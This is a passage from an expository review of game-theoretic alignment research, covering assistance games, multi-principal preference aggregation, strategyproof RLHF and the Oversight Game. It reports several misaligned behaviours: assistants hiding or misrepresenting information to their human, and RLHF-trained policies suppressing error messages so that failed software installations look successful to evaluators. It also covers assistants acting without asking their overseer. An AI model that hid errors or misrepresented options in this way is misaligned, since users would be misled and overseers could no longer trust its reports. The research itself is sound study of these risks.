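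Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn in two ways. She may see enough accidents to become suspicious, or the robot can ask whenever it finds a fault, even though she ignores the first question, so that she takes the next one seriously. The second way is faster, but it works only if she knows that the robot never asks without a reason.

### Reasons to hide things

A human who ignores what a question implies can also do worse with more information. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, such a human and her assistant get an average payoff of 1/3 when she sees the state in detail, but 1/2 when she sees it in less detail. She then approves a broader group of cases, and the assistant can screen out the bad ones. An assistant that controlled what she saw would therefore have a reason to show her less.

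*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility in a much broader class of games. A partially observable assistance game is like CIRL, except that each player may see only part of the world. Each player's actions can change what the other sees.

Emmons and colleagues define interference by comparing how informative signals are. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, for example by dropping details or adding random noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second. A full version number is more informative than its first digit. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her a more informative signal.

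They find three reasons for an assistant with the right goal to interfere.

An assistant may hide information from a human to pass on what it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some of them are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list, and the best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four of the eight available versions are compatible, she picks a compatible one half the time from the full list and every time from the shortened list.

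The assistant has interfered under the definition, since the human could have produced a shorter list from the full one. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, and she can't learn that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore apply the same comparison to whole policies. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant couldn't give the human more information by switching to another policy with the same effects and rewards.

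The assistant needs to remove items even if the human plays optimally, unless it has no private information or can send her messages that convey everything it sees. Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so they expect some interference even from assistants that can send messages.

An assistant may misrepresent a human's options in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them accurately, her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, so it needs to know her stronger preference. It can find out by making one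 of the machines look as if it had graphics chips.

In the paper's example, a good choice is worth 1 now and 10 later, and a bad one is worth nothing. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the honest display yields 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. The false display makes her first choice a guess, worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is then always right, for a total of 10.5.

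This reason disappears if the human plays optimally. She could use her choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "graphics chips" whatever is on offer. But the assistant would have to agree to the code beforehand, and she would often have to take the brand she likes less. It is more practical to give her a way to state her preferences. If both players can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the human chooses what she likes. Emmons and colleagues concede that the assistant could just ask, but argue that this becomes tiresome when it has many decisions to make.

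An assistant may withhold information to make an error-prone choice easier. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value.

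| She reads | Gap she sees | Chance of a mistake | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better, although a human who played optimally would do equally well with either document. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so messages wouldn't help. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to the manual being more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include that. The manual does worse only because the human sometimes learns from it, correctly, that the choice hardly matters, and in their model she then becomes careless. If people err mainly because documents are long, the case for summaries may be much stronger than this example suggests.

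### Uncertain but not misled

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference and avoid the word "deception" because the human can keep calibrated beliefs. This means that things she considers 70 per cent likely turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time. To stay calibrated, she needs to know the rules of the game and the assistant's policy, or at least accurate probabilities for the policies it might be following. She can then treat the assistant as part of her environment and update by Bayes' rule. Interference leaves her less certain without making her systematically wrong. For example, if real and false displays of a machine with graphics chips were equally common, she would know that each display had an even chance of being false.

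The display tests the user's preferences because she chooses whichever machine looks better to her. The test depends on her knowing the assistant's policy, which is a lot to know about an assistant. A user who didn't know the policy would be wrong about what she was getting, and would find it hard to tell interference from deception.

Emmons and colleagues also measured when hiding products helps, using simulations without human participants. The simulated human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for some of them and can hide products before she chooses. The best ones to hide are those with the lowest second numbers, counting any the assistant can't see as 0.5. Hiding a product gives the human some of the assistant's information, but prevents her from using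 her own information about that product.

When the assistant saw two of the second numbers and the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more rational, the loss from hiding four grew. The averages at the two extremes follow from the rules of the game.

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best she sees |
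|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Even with a human who never makes a mistake, hiding one product is slightly better than hiding none. If the assistant has no private information, hiding anything lowers the average, and the more it knows, the more it should hide.

### Training on what looks good

Every assistant discussed so far is rewarded according to what actually happens. But developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a model learns from this training when the people can't see everything it did.

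In the main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it openly, or attempt it with error messages switched off. If the installation fails with error messages off, the log is empty, just as it is when the assistant skips the installation.

Suppose that a working installation is worth 10, a failed one −10 and skipping 0, and that attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time. An attempt is worth −2 on average, so the assistant should skip. But suppose the evaluator thinks an empty log has only a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, and so values such a log at −1.

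| | True average | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −1 |
| Attempt openly | −2 | −2 |
| Attempt with errors hidden | −2 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 |

RLHF will favour the third option because it rewards whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more than the truly best policy, and the trained policy looks better as a result. In their own version, hiding errors carries a penalty, and open installation looks better if the evaluator is suspicious enough. Their simulated training runs switched between hiding errors and open installation at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

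The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate its work. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, training can favour producing a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that RLHF favours over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these faults.

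An assistance game gives the opposite incentive in a similar setting. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment averages −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs it only when it will work, and their average payoff is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors. It gains nothing by appearing to succeed, because its payoff depends on the experiment and not on her opinion of its work.

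One possible fix for RLHF is to model how the evaluator's beliefs affect her feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong, and it found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback was compatible with more than one account of what the evaluator wanted. The same ambiguity caused the method to fail in the fourth case. The method also requires developers to know what each evaluator believes about things she can't see, although small errors about those beliefs do little harm when the feedback is unambiguous.

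The problem would go away if evaluators knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. In the installation example, an evaluator who knew that the assistant always attempts the job with errors hidden would read an empty log as a failure and correctly value it at −10. The human's beliefs stay calibrated in Emmons and colleagues' games because she has this same knowledge, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training. Emmons and colleagues show that a human could track these changes if she knew the starting policy and the update rule, but nobody rating a language model's answers can work out how each update changes its behaviour.

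## One assistant with several principals

Two people share a flat, and their assistant sets the thermostat. One likes 18 degrees and the other likes 22, so no temperature suits both. An assistant with a single principal can take her reward as its own, but this one has to combine two people's rewards, so its payoff differs from each of theirs. A person may therefore gain by misleading the shared assistant, even though she would only hurt herself by misleading one that served her alone.

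Suppose one person's ideal temperature is 18 degrees and another's is 22. The assistant watches how each heats their own bedroom, infers their ideals, and sets the living room to the mean, which is 20. If the first person heats her bedroom as if her ideal were 14, the mean falls to 18, which is what she wanted. The second can raise it again by acting as if his ideal were 26 or more, and she can respond in turn. If the bedroom heaters run from 10 to 30 degrees, the two end up at opposite extremes and the living room is at 20 again. If the heaters stop at 26, she settles at 10 and he settles at 26, so the limit on the heaters gives her the 18 degrees she wanted.

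If a third flatmate likes 21, the assistant can use a better rule and choose the median of the three ideals, which is 21. The person who likes 18 can't lower it by acting as if she liked 14, because the median would still be 21. She could change it only by pretending to like more than 21, which would make the room warmer. Similarly, the person who likes 22 could only make the room cooler, and the one who likes 21 is already content. The economist Hervé Moulin studied such rules in 1980. They work when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal and likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal on either side. However, the median ignores how much people care. The assistant would still choose 21 even if that made the first person ill and the others would hardly notice 19.

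### Gibbard's theorem

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to one assistant acting for N people, each with a private reward function. The assistant tries to maximise an aggregate of their rewards, usually the sum, while each person maximises her own. In the version the paper analyses most, everyone first demonstrates what they like, and the assistant then acts alone.

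"Multi-Principal Assistance Games" calls a rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour "straightforward" if every person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. It uses a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that a straightforward rule with no randomness must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes. This holds if people may have any preferences, and if they care little about the demonstration compared with what the assistant does afterwards. Gibbard's 1978 extension of the theorem shows that allowing randomness adds few options. The assistant could pick one person at random and follow her wishes, which gives nobody a reason to lie, but then it would never choose a compromise.

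The median is exempt from the theorem only because preferences about temperature are single-peaked. Fickinger and colleagues expect that preferences in real tasks will not always be. For example, someone may be happy to eat at six or at nine but not at half past seven.

Designers also can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) examine a standard form of IRL that makes the assistant's behaviour match the average features of all the demonstrations. A person who wants the average of N demonstrations to equal her own ideal should aim for N times that ideal, minus the sum of what the others show. For the first flatmate this is 2 × 18 − 22 = 14. In a larger task there may be no demonstration with exactly the right features, but a computer can find the closest one in polynomial time.

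A real example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

### When misleading the assistant is expensive

The flatmate who pretends to like 14 degrees has to sleep in a cold bedroom. Fickinger and colleagues build on this. They suppose that each person maximises

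β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her reward from what the assistant then does)

The parameter β measures how much the demonstration matters to the person giving it. A game is called "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own work.

If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and β is greater than M, they prove that every rule is straightforward. When the demonstration and the assistant's response are one action each, this is because a person who chooses anything but a favourite action loses at least β and can gain at most M from the assistant's response. If she has two equal favourites, she may still choose between them tactically. If the assistant takes many actions in response, the possible gain grows and β has to grow with it. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the condition is that β exceeds M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between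 anyone's best and next-best reward.

These conditions are demanding. In the paper's grid-world simulation, honesty became the strategic person's best choice only when β was above about 100. An assistant that watches someone for an hour and then works for her for years would have a low β.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one has voted for her second choice and one for her third. If she votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4 to her.

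| | Vote for favourite | Vote for second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Voting brings no reward** | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| **She also receives what she votes for (β = 1)** | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With β = 1 she votes honestly, but someone with values of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 would still vote tactically. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible sets of values that add up to 1 give a voter some reason to vote tactically when voting brings no reward, and a ninth do when β = 1.

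### Taking turns at the controls

A designer can make lying less rewarding by having people demonstrate for longer. Fickinger and colleagues model this as a bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Each person knows what every arm is worth to her. In each round, the assistant either pulls an arm itself or lets one person pull one. The assistant sees which arm she chooses but not her reward.

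Even honest people can leave the assistant badly informed.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Second person** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Arm 2 is best for the pair, but neither person ever pulls it. An assistant that commits to the arm it has seen people choose loses 0.2 in every later round. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, some sets of rewards make the total loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone always picks a favourite arm. If the assistant serves only one such person, it can copy her choices and lose nothing.

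To deal with dishonest people, they let each person control the machine for T rounds before the assistant makes one final choice. Let R be the value of her favourite arm and Δ the gap between it and her next best. If

T > R / ((1 − γ)Δ)

then any strategy that picks a favourite less than a fraction γ of the time is worse for her than an honest one. With R = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this takes more than 30 rounds. By then, straying from her favourite over a tenth of the time costs her more than the final choice could be worth.

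The assistant can turn this into a vote by counting the arm each person pulled most often. To change her vote, a person would have to pull another arm at least half the time. If everyone's favourite arm is worth less than C and beats their next best by more than ε, honesty is the best strategy for everyone once the number of rounds each person plays, T, is greater than 2C/ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, each person needs more than 20 rounds. No one is a dictator and there can be more than two outcomes, so the vote avoids Gibbard's conclusion by breaking his assumption that people lose nothing by demonstrating dishonestly. But during those rounds the machine serves only one person at a time, and the vote still can't show that arm 2 is the best compromise.

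Another of their mechanisms gets people to reveal their whole ranking. The assistant carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so someone who prefers rewards sooner works down her list from the top. An arm scores 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on. About half the time the assistant picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with a probability proportional to its score. With M arms, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the average total this achieves. This guarantee covers the worst case, but the mechanism can still do poorly in easy cases. In the table above, it picks arm 2 only about 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a random choice would, because rankings don't show that both people like arm 2 nearly as much as their favourite.

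### Exaggeration in preference training

Paid labelers who compare a language model's answers don't have to live with the answers they choose, so their demonstrations have almost no direct consequences for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want to steer the finished model towards their own preferences, and gives an example with two labelers and two possible answers.

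| | First labeler | Second labeler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Answer B** | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises the total picks A. The method estimates how much each labeler cares from how consistently she chooses, assuming that labelers are Boltzmann-rational with a reliability parameter of 1. The first labeler's gap is 1/4, so if she is honest she chooses B about 56 per cent of the time. If she exaggerates her consistency and chooses B 68 per cent of the time, the method estimates her gap as 3/4. That outweighs the second labeler's gap of 1/2, so training favours B.

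Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeler who labels dishonestly can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, in which honest labelling is always a labeler's best strategy. With k labelers, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. This limit follows from Gibbard's theorem, since a method that obeys one labeler can fail all the others.

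One proposed algorithm uses medians to limit what labelers can gain by lying. It estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for every feature. It accounts for uncertainty in its estimates by assuming the worst case. The gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The proof requires rewards that are linear in known features, enough data about every policy that lying could produce, and a model that can adjust each feature independently. With more labelers and data, the result also approaches the best possible average, but only if opinions are spread evenly. If a third of labelers give a feature a weight of 9 and the rest give it −1, the average is positive but the median is −1, however many labelers there are.

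A simpler defence is to stop labelers from expressing how strongly they prefer an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if every labeler always chooses the answer she prefers, however slight her preference, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue. The first labeler can't exaggerate by being more consistent if she already picks B every time. As with the median, the method then can't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

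*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead tries to discourage lying by adjusting workers' influence or payment so that honest feedback earns them more in the long run. This resembles a collegial game, except that the penalty for lying is lost influence rather than the cold bedroom.

It is unclear how often labelers misreport their preferences strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but many presumably don't understand it. A more basic problem is that labelers may have no settled preference to misreport, and incentives for honesty can't fix an answer made up on the spot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent labelers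 reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful.

### Principals who expect different things

People who share an assistant may also disagree about facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't yet seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

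If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the cake's colour. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can follow that policy.

They describe all the policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. The robot starts with a weight for each principal and multiplies it by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot has since observed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) had already stated this result. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5, a red cake changes them to 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole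 cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. If they had been 60 per cent sure of their colours, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.2, so splitting the cake would score 10 and giving it all to Alice would score 9.

When principals share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to the economist John Harsanyi's older theorem that the agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum. When their beliefs differ, the weights can shift drastically. If Alice assigns probability 0.6 to what happens on each of ten days, and Bob assigns it 0.4, her weight relative to his grows about 58-fold.

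The agreement is efficient only according to the principals' own beliefs, which can't both be right. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total of 30, and splitting the cake would have produced 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each principal gets 15 on average instead of 20. Critch and Russell hope that such agreements will make countries more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race each other to build one, but they acknowledge that the principals would have to uphold the contract after the bets had been settled. They also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished trying to change one another's minds, which rules out lying about beliefs to get a better bet.

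### How much talking agreement takes

People could try to reach a common view before the assistant acts. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much communication that would take. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives, each of which assigns every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until their estimates of each objective's value very probably differ by no more than ε.

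Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The proof builds on Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, which covers two agents who each have a private number and have to agree on the scaled sum. If one agent sends too few bits, the other can't narrow down the sender's number enough to make a close estimate. Nayebi applies this argument to every pair of agents and every objective, then adds up the bits.

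The total doesn't have to be large. With ten agents, a hundred objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or roughly three pages of text, ignoring constants. The total becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives or agents is astronomical, as it might be if people wanted something different in every possible situation. The N² factor is also doubtful, because it assumes that no message can help more than one pair of agents. In Nayebi's example, everyone could send their number to one member, who would add them up and send back the sum, so the number of bits would grow only slightly faster than N. This objection doesn't apply to the dependence on the number of objectives.

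Different starting beliefs may matter more. Aaronson showed that two agents with the same prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on the task's number of states. Without a common prior, the number of messages in Nayebi's method grows in proportion to the number of states. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states. CIRL avoids this growth by assuming that the human and the assistant start with the same prior.

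Nayebi's agents are honest and try to estimate the same functions. But the flatmates could agree perfectly about how much each of them likes every temperature and still want different temperatures.

### Choosing the principals

Each of these models starts by specifying who the principals are. LaCroix argues that much of the alignment problem lies in this choice, because a system is only ever aligned relative to a particular set of principals. The same system can serve its developers and customers well while harming people who never chose to use it. LaCroix calls the first group shareholders, in a broad sense that includes users and regulators, and the second group stakeholders. Aligning a system with "the values of humanity" doesn't avoid the choice, because people's values conflict and the few they all share are too abstract to determine what the system should do.

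The designer of each game makes this choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the population whose preferences matter. Critch and Russell's theorem specifies how weights should change but not what they should be at the start. In the bandit game, Fickinger and colleagues make each person's rewards add up to 1, so caring more doesn't give anyone more weight. These are reasonable ways to get a theorem, but they are also decisions about whose interests count and by how much. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, likewise observe that methods for balancing groups' interests depend strongly on which measure of welfare the designer picks.

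Software can treat several principals as one without anyone noticing. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that language models usually learn from conversations with a single user. When several people talk to a model, the software often puts all their messages into a single user turn, although they may have different interests and things to keep private from one another.

In the flat, setting the living room to the median of 18, 21 and 22 degrees means that no one can gain by exaggerating their preference. But if the landlord, who pays for the heating and prefers 16 degrees, replaces the person who prefers 22, the median falls from 21 to 18. The person who prefers 18 then gets exactly the temperature she wants, which she could not have achieved by lying about her preference.

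One response is to seek agreement on a fair procedure for making such choices, even if people still disagree about values. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who has authority. But agreement on a procedure wouldn't correct a badly specified objective or let outsiders see what a system is doing. People with more power, expertise and information would probably have more influence over the procedure too.

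## The Oversight Game and ranked utilities

Most of the assistants discussed so far must infer what a person wants before they can help. Two proposals from 2025 try to make assistants defer to people without this step. One trains an assistant to recognize when asking is worthwhile, and the other rewards it for asking every time.

### Act or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, start with an already trained AI system that nobody can alter. They add a layer that decides at each step whether the system carries out its proposed action or asks the human first. The human simultaneously decides whether to trust the system or oversee it.

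| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acts** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Assistant asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can approve the action, replace it or switch the system off |

Asking and overseeing make a difference only when the assistant does the first and the human does the second. Overman and Bayati have the players move simultaneously because people can't review every decision as it comes up, and an assistant that always waits for permission is of little use for automation. The off-switch game is a special case with one round, in which the human always oversees and can only approve the action or switch the system off.

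In the off-switch game, the assistant defers because it is unsure what the human wants. In the Oversight Game, it needs no beliefs about her wishes, because it learns by trial and error when asking her gives it a higher payoff. But the two players' payoffs may differ, so something has to stop the assistant from benefiting in ways that make the human worse off.

### One function for two players

Overman and Bayati's solution is to require a Markov potential game, which Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) defined in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. A Markov game has states and transitions like those in CIRL, but each player can have a different reward. A player's value, V, is the total discounted reward that she expects from a given state. The game is a Markov potential game if there is one function Φ, the potential, such that whenever one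 player changes policy and the others don't,

change in that player's V = change in Φ

This has to be true for every player, every starting state and every set of policies. Any shared-payoff game qualifies, with the shared value as Φ. The players' values can also differ, but only by a term that depends on the other player's policy:

V_A = Φ + U_A(human's policy)

V_H = Φ + U_H(assistant's policy)

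Suppose the assistant switches from asking to acting in one state and doesn't lose by it. The human's policy hasn't changed, so U_A hasn't either, and Φ can't have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_H, so she can lose only if U_H falls. Overman and Bayati rule this out with a second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption that U_H never falls when the assistant switches from asking to acting. Under both conditions, the assistant can't gain from more autonomy at the human's expense, even over a long series of such switches.

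For example, suppose an assistant is about to book a train. If it asks and the human oversees, she will change the booking to a later train. She loses 1 point if the assistant asks and another if she oversees. The assistant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Later train is worth 2 less to both | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acts** | 5, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Assistant asks** | 5, 1 | 3, −2 |

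If the game has a potential, every change in the switching player's payoff is a change in the same function, so the changes around the table must add up to zero. Going clockwise from the top left, the human loses 1, the assistant loses 2, the human gains 3 and the assistant gains nothing, which does add up to zero. If the human oversees, the assistant gains 2 by acting without asking, and the human gains 3 because she gets the better train without being interrupted.

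| Later train is worth 2 less to the assistant but 4 more to the human | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acts** | 5, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Assistant asks** | 5, 1 | 3, 4 |

This time the changes are −1, −2, −3 and 0, which add up to −6, so the game has no potential. If the human oversees, the assistant still gains 2 by acting, but she loses 3. She then has no reason to oversee, so she trusts the assistant, and it never asks.

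In any one-round game of this kind with fixed costs for asking and overseeing, the total is zero only if a correction changes both players' outcomes by the same amount, so the players may bear different costs but can't disagree about how much a correction helps. Yet people want oversight mainly for cases where they and the assistant might disagree about this.

Without the ask-burden assumption, a potential isn't enough for the guarantee. Suppose that in the first table the human likes being asked because she learns about her trip, so being asked adds 4 to her payoff instead of subtracting 1. Her payoffs in the bottom row become 6 and 3, and the changes still add up to zero, so the game still has a potential. But if she is overseeing, the assistant gains 2 by acting instead of asking, and she loses 2. The guarantee can also fail if asking lowers the assistant's payoff more than hers, because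 the assistant may then act just to avoid that loss.

### Who guarantees the condition

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward. The theorem then reduces to the claim that whatever raises a shared payoff is good for both players. Overman and Bayati also offer a scheme for players with different rewards, in which the human can only approve the action or shut the system down. Shutdown is worth 0 to both, the assistant loses nothing by asking, and the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the assistant. These rules satisfy the ask-burden assumption, but the designer still has to ensure that the game has a potential. A one-round game has a potential only if the action is worth the same to both players.

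It is harder to check whether a longer game is a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can have a potential in every state considered separately and still not be one, because actions also affect which state comes next. One of their sufficient conditions is that each state has a potential and the players' actions don't affect the transitions between states. The Oversight Game generally can't meet that condition, because a correction is meant to change what happens next.

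Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for games that nearly meet the condition. If each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the assistant can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400κ.

So the guarantee has to come from whoever sets the rewards. Designers can choose the assistant's reward even if they don't understand the underlying system, because the assistant in this game is only a layer added to that system. However, the theorem then covers only the layer's decisions about when to ask, not the goals of the system that proposes the actions.

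### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati's shared reward combines a large penalty for unsafe actions with small penalties for asking and for overseeing. They prove that if the penalty for unsafe actions is large enough, the best pair of policies never takes an unsafe action and otherwise uses as little oversight as possible.

But the players may not find the best pair. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if each player gradually improves its own policy, the players approach an equilibrium in any Markov potential game. Getting within ε of one takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, or 1/ε⁶ if the players estimate their gradients from samples. The equilibrium they reach can be a bad one. With the costs from Overman and Bayati's first experiment, and ignoring later steps, an unsafe proposal gives these shared payoffs:

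| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acts** | −50 | −50.05 |
| **Assistant asks** | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The best outcome is for the assistant to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also an equilibrium for the assistant to act and the human to trust, because nobody gains by asking a human who never oversees, or by overseeing an assistant that never asks. This is the same coordination problem as in the dinner game, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee safety. With these payoffs the bad equilibrium is easy to escape, since the assistant does better by asking if the human oversees more than 0.2 per cent of the time.

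In the experiment, the researchers trained an agent to cross a 15 × 15 grid of four rooms from one corner to the other. They then marked a random quarter of the open squares as forbidden, leaving a safe route. The trained agent went straight through the forbidden squares. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, a random safe move replaced the agent's move, to represent an overseer who could recognise danger but didn't know the way. Over 10,000 rounds of training, violations fell to zero, and the agent still reached the goal, but by a longer route. Both players intervened often until about round 3,500, then learned to intervene mainly near forbidden squares.

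A 2026 revision of the paper added a version with unequal penalties, where only the assistant lost points for asking (0.05) and only the human lost points for overseeing (0.5). Violations again fell to zero. The assistant asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent. The weaker guarantee applies here, with κ = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would still hold if the human lost up to 200 points, the same loss as from four violations, so it does little to explain why there were none.

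In the revision, Overman and Bayati also tested two language models on tasks that involve software tools. They took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a safety benchmark, and had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each into a small game with about ten states, of which two on average were risky. They used 114 games for training and 30 for testing. Both players were versions of Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and they trained each separately on the same reward. The reward deducted 3 points each for asking and overseeing, added 30 for finishing the task, and deducted between 18 and 50 for violations.

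In one scenario, a user wants the smart lock on her door to admit everyone she has invited to a party. The assistant might misread the guest list, or give the guests permanent access because she didn't say when the party ends. If it never asks, the average score is −32 because of these risks. If it asks at every step and the human always oversees, the penalties for asking and overseeing lower the score to about −18. Asking and overseeing only at the two risky steps scores about 11 to 13 by the same arithmetic, although the paper reports about 21.

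The paper gives averages for ten successful training runs:

| | Assistant asks | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky states** | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| **Safe states** | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Both models were prompted to intervene when a task was ambiguous or risky, and before training they already intervened about 85 per cent of the time in risky states and 40 to 50 per cent in safe ones. Training therefore mostly taught them to stop intervening unnecessarily. The results show that two models with a shared reward can learn to divide this work sensibly. This isn't evidence about players whose interests conflict, or about real overseers, because the "human" was also a language model.

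### Five ranked parts

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference directly into the assistant's utility. The utility has only five parts because Nayebi had found that agreement becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. The paper uses the partially observable off-switch game, but also lets the assistant send messages to the human.

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
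| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2. Access to the switch | 0, minus any change in the probability that the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
| 5. Task | Between −B and B |

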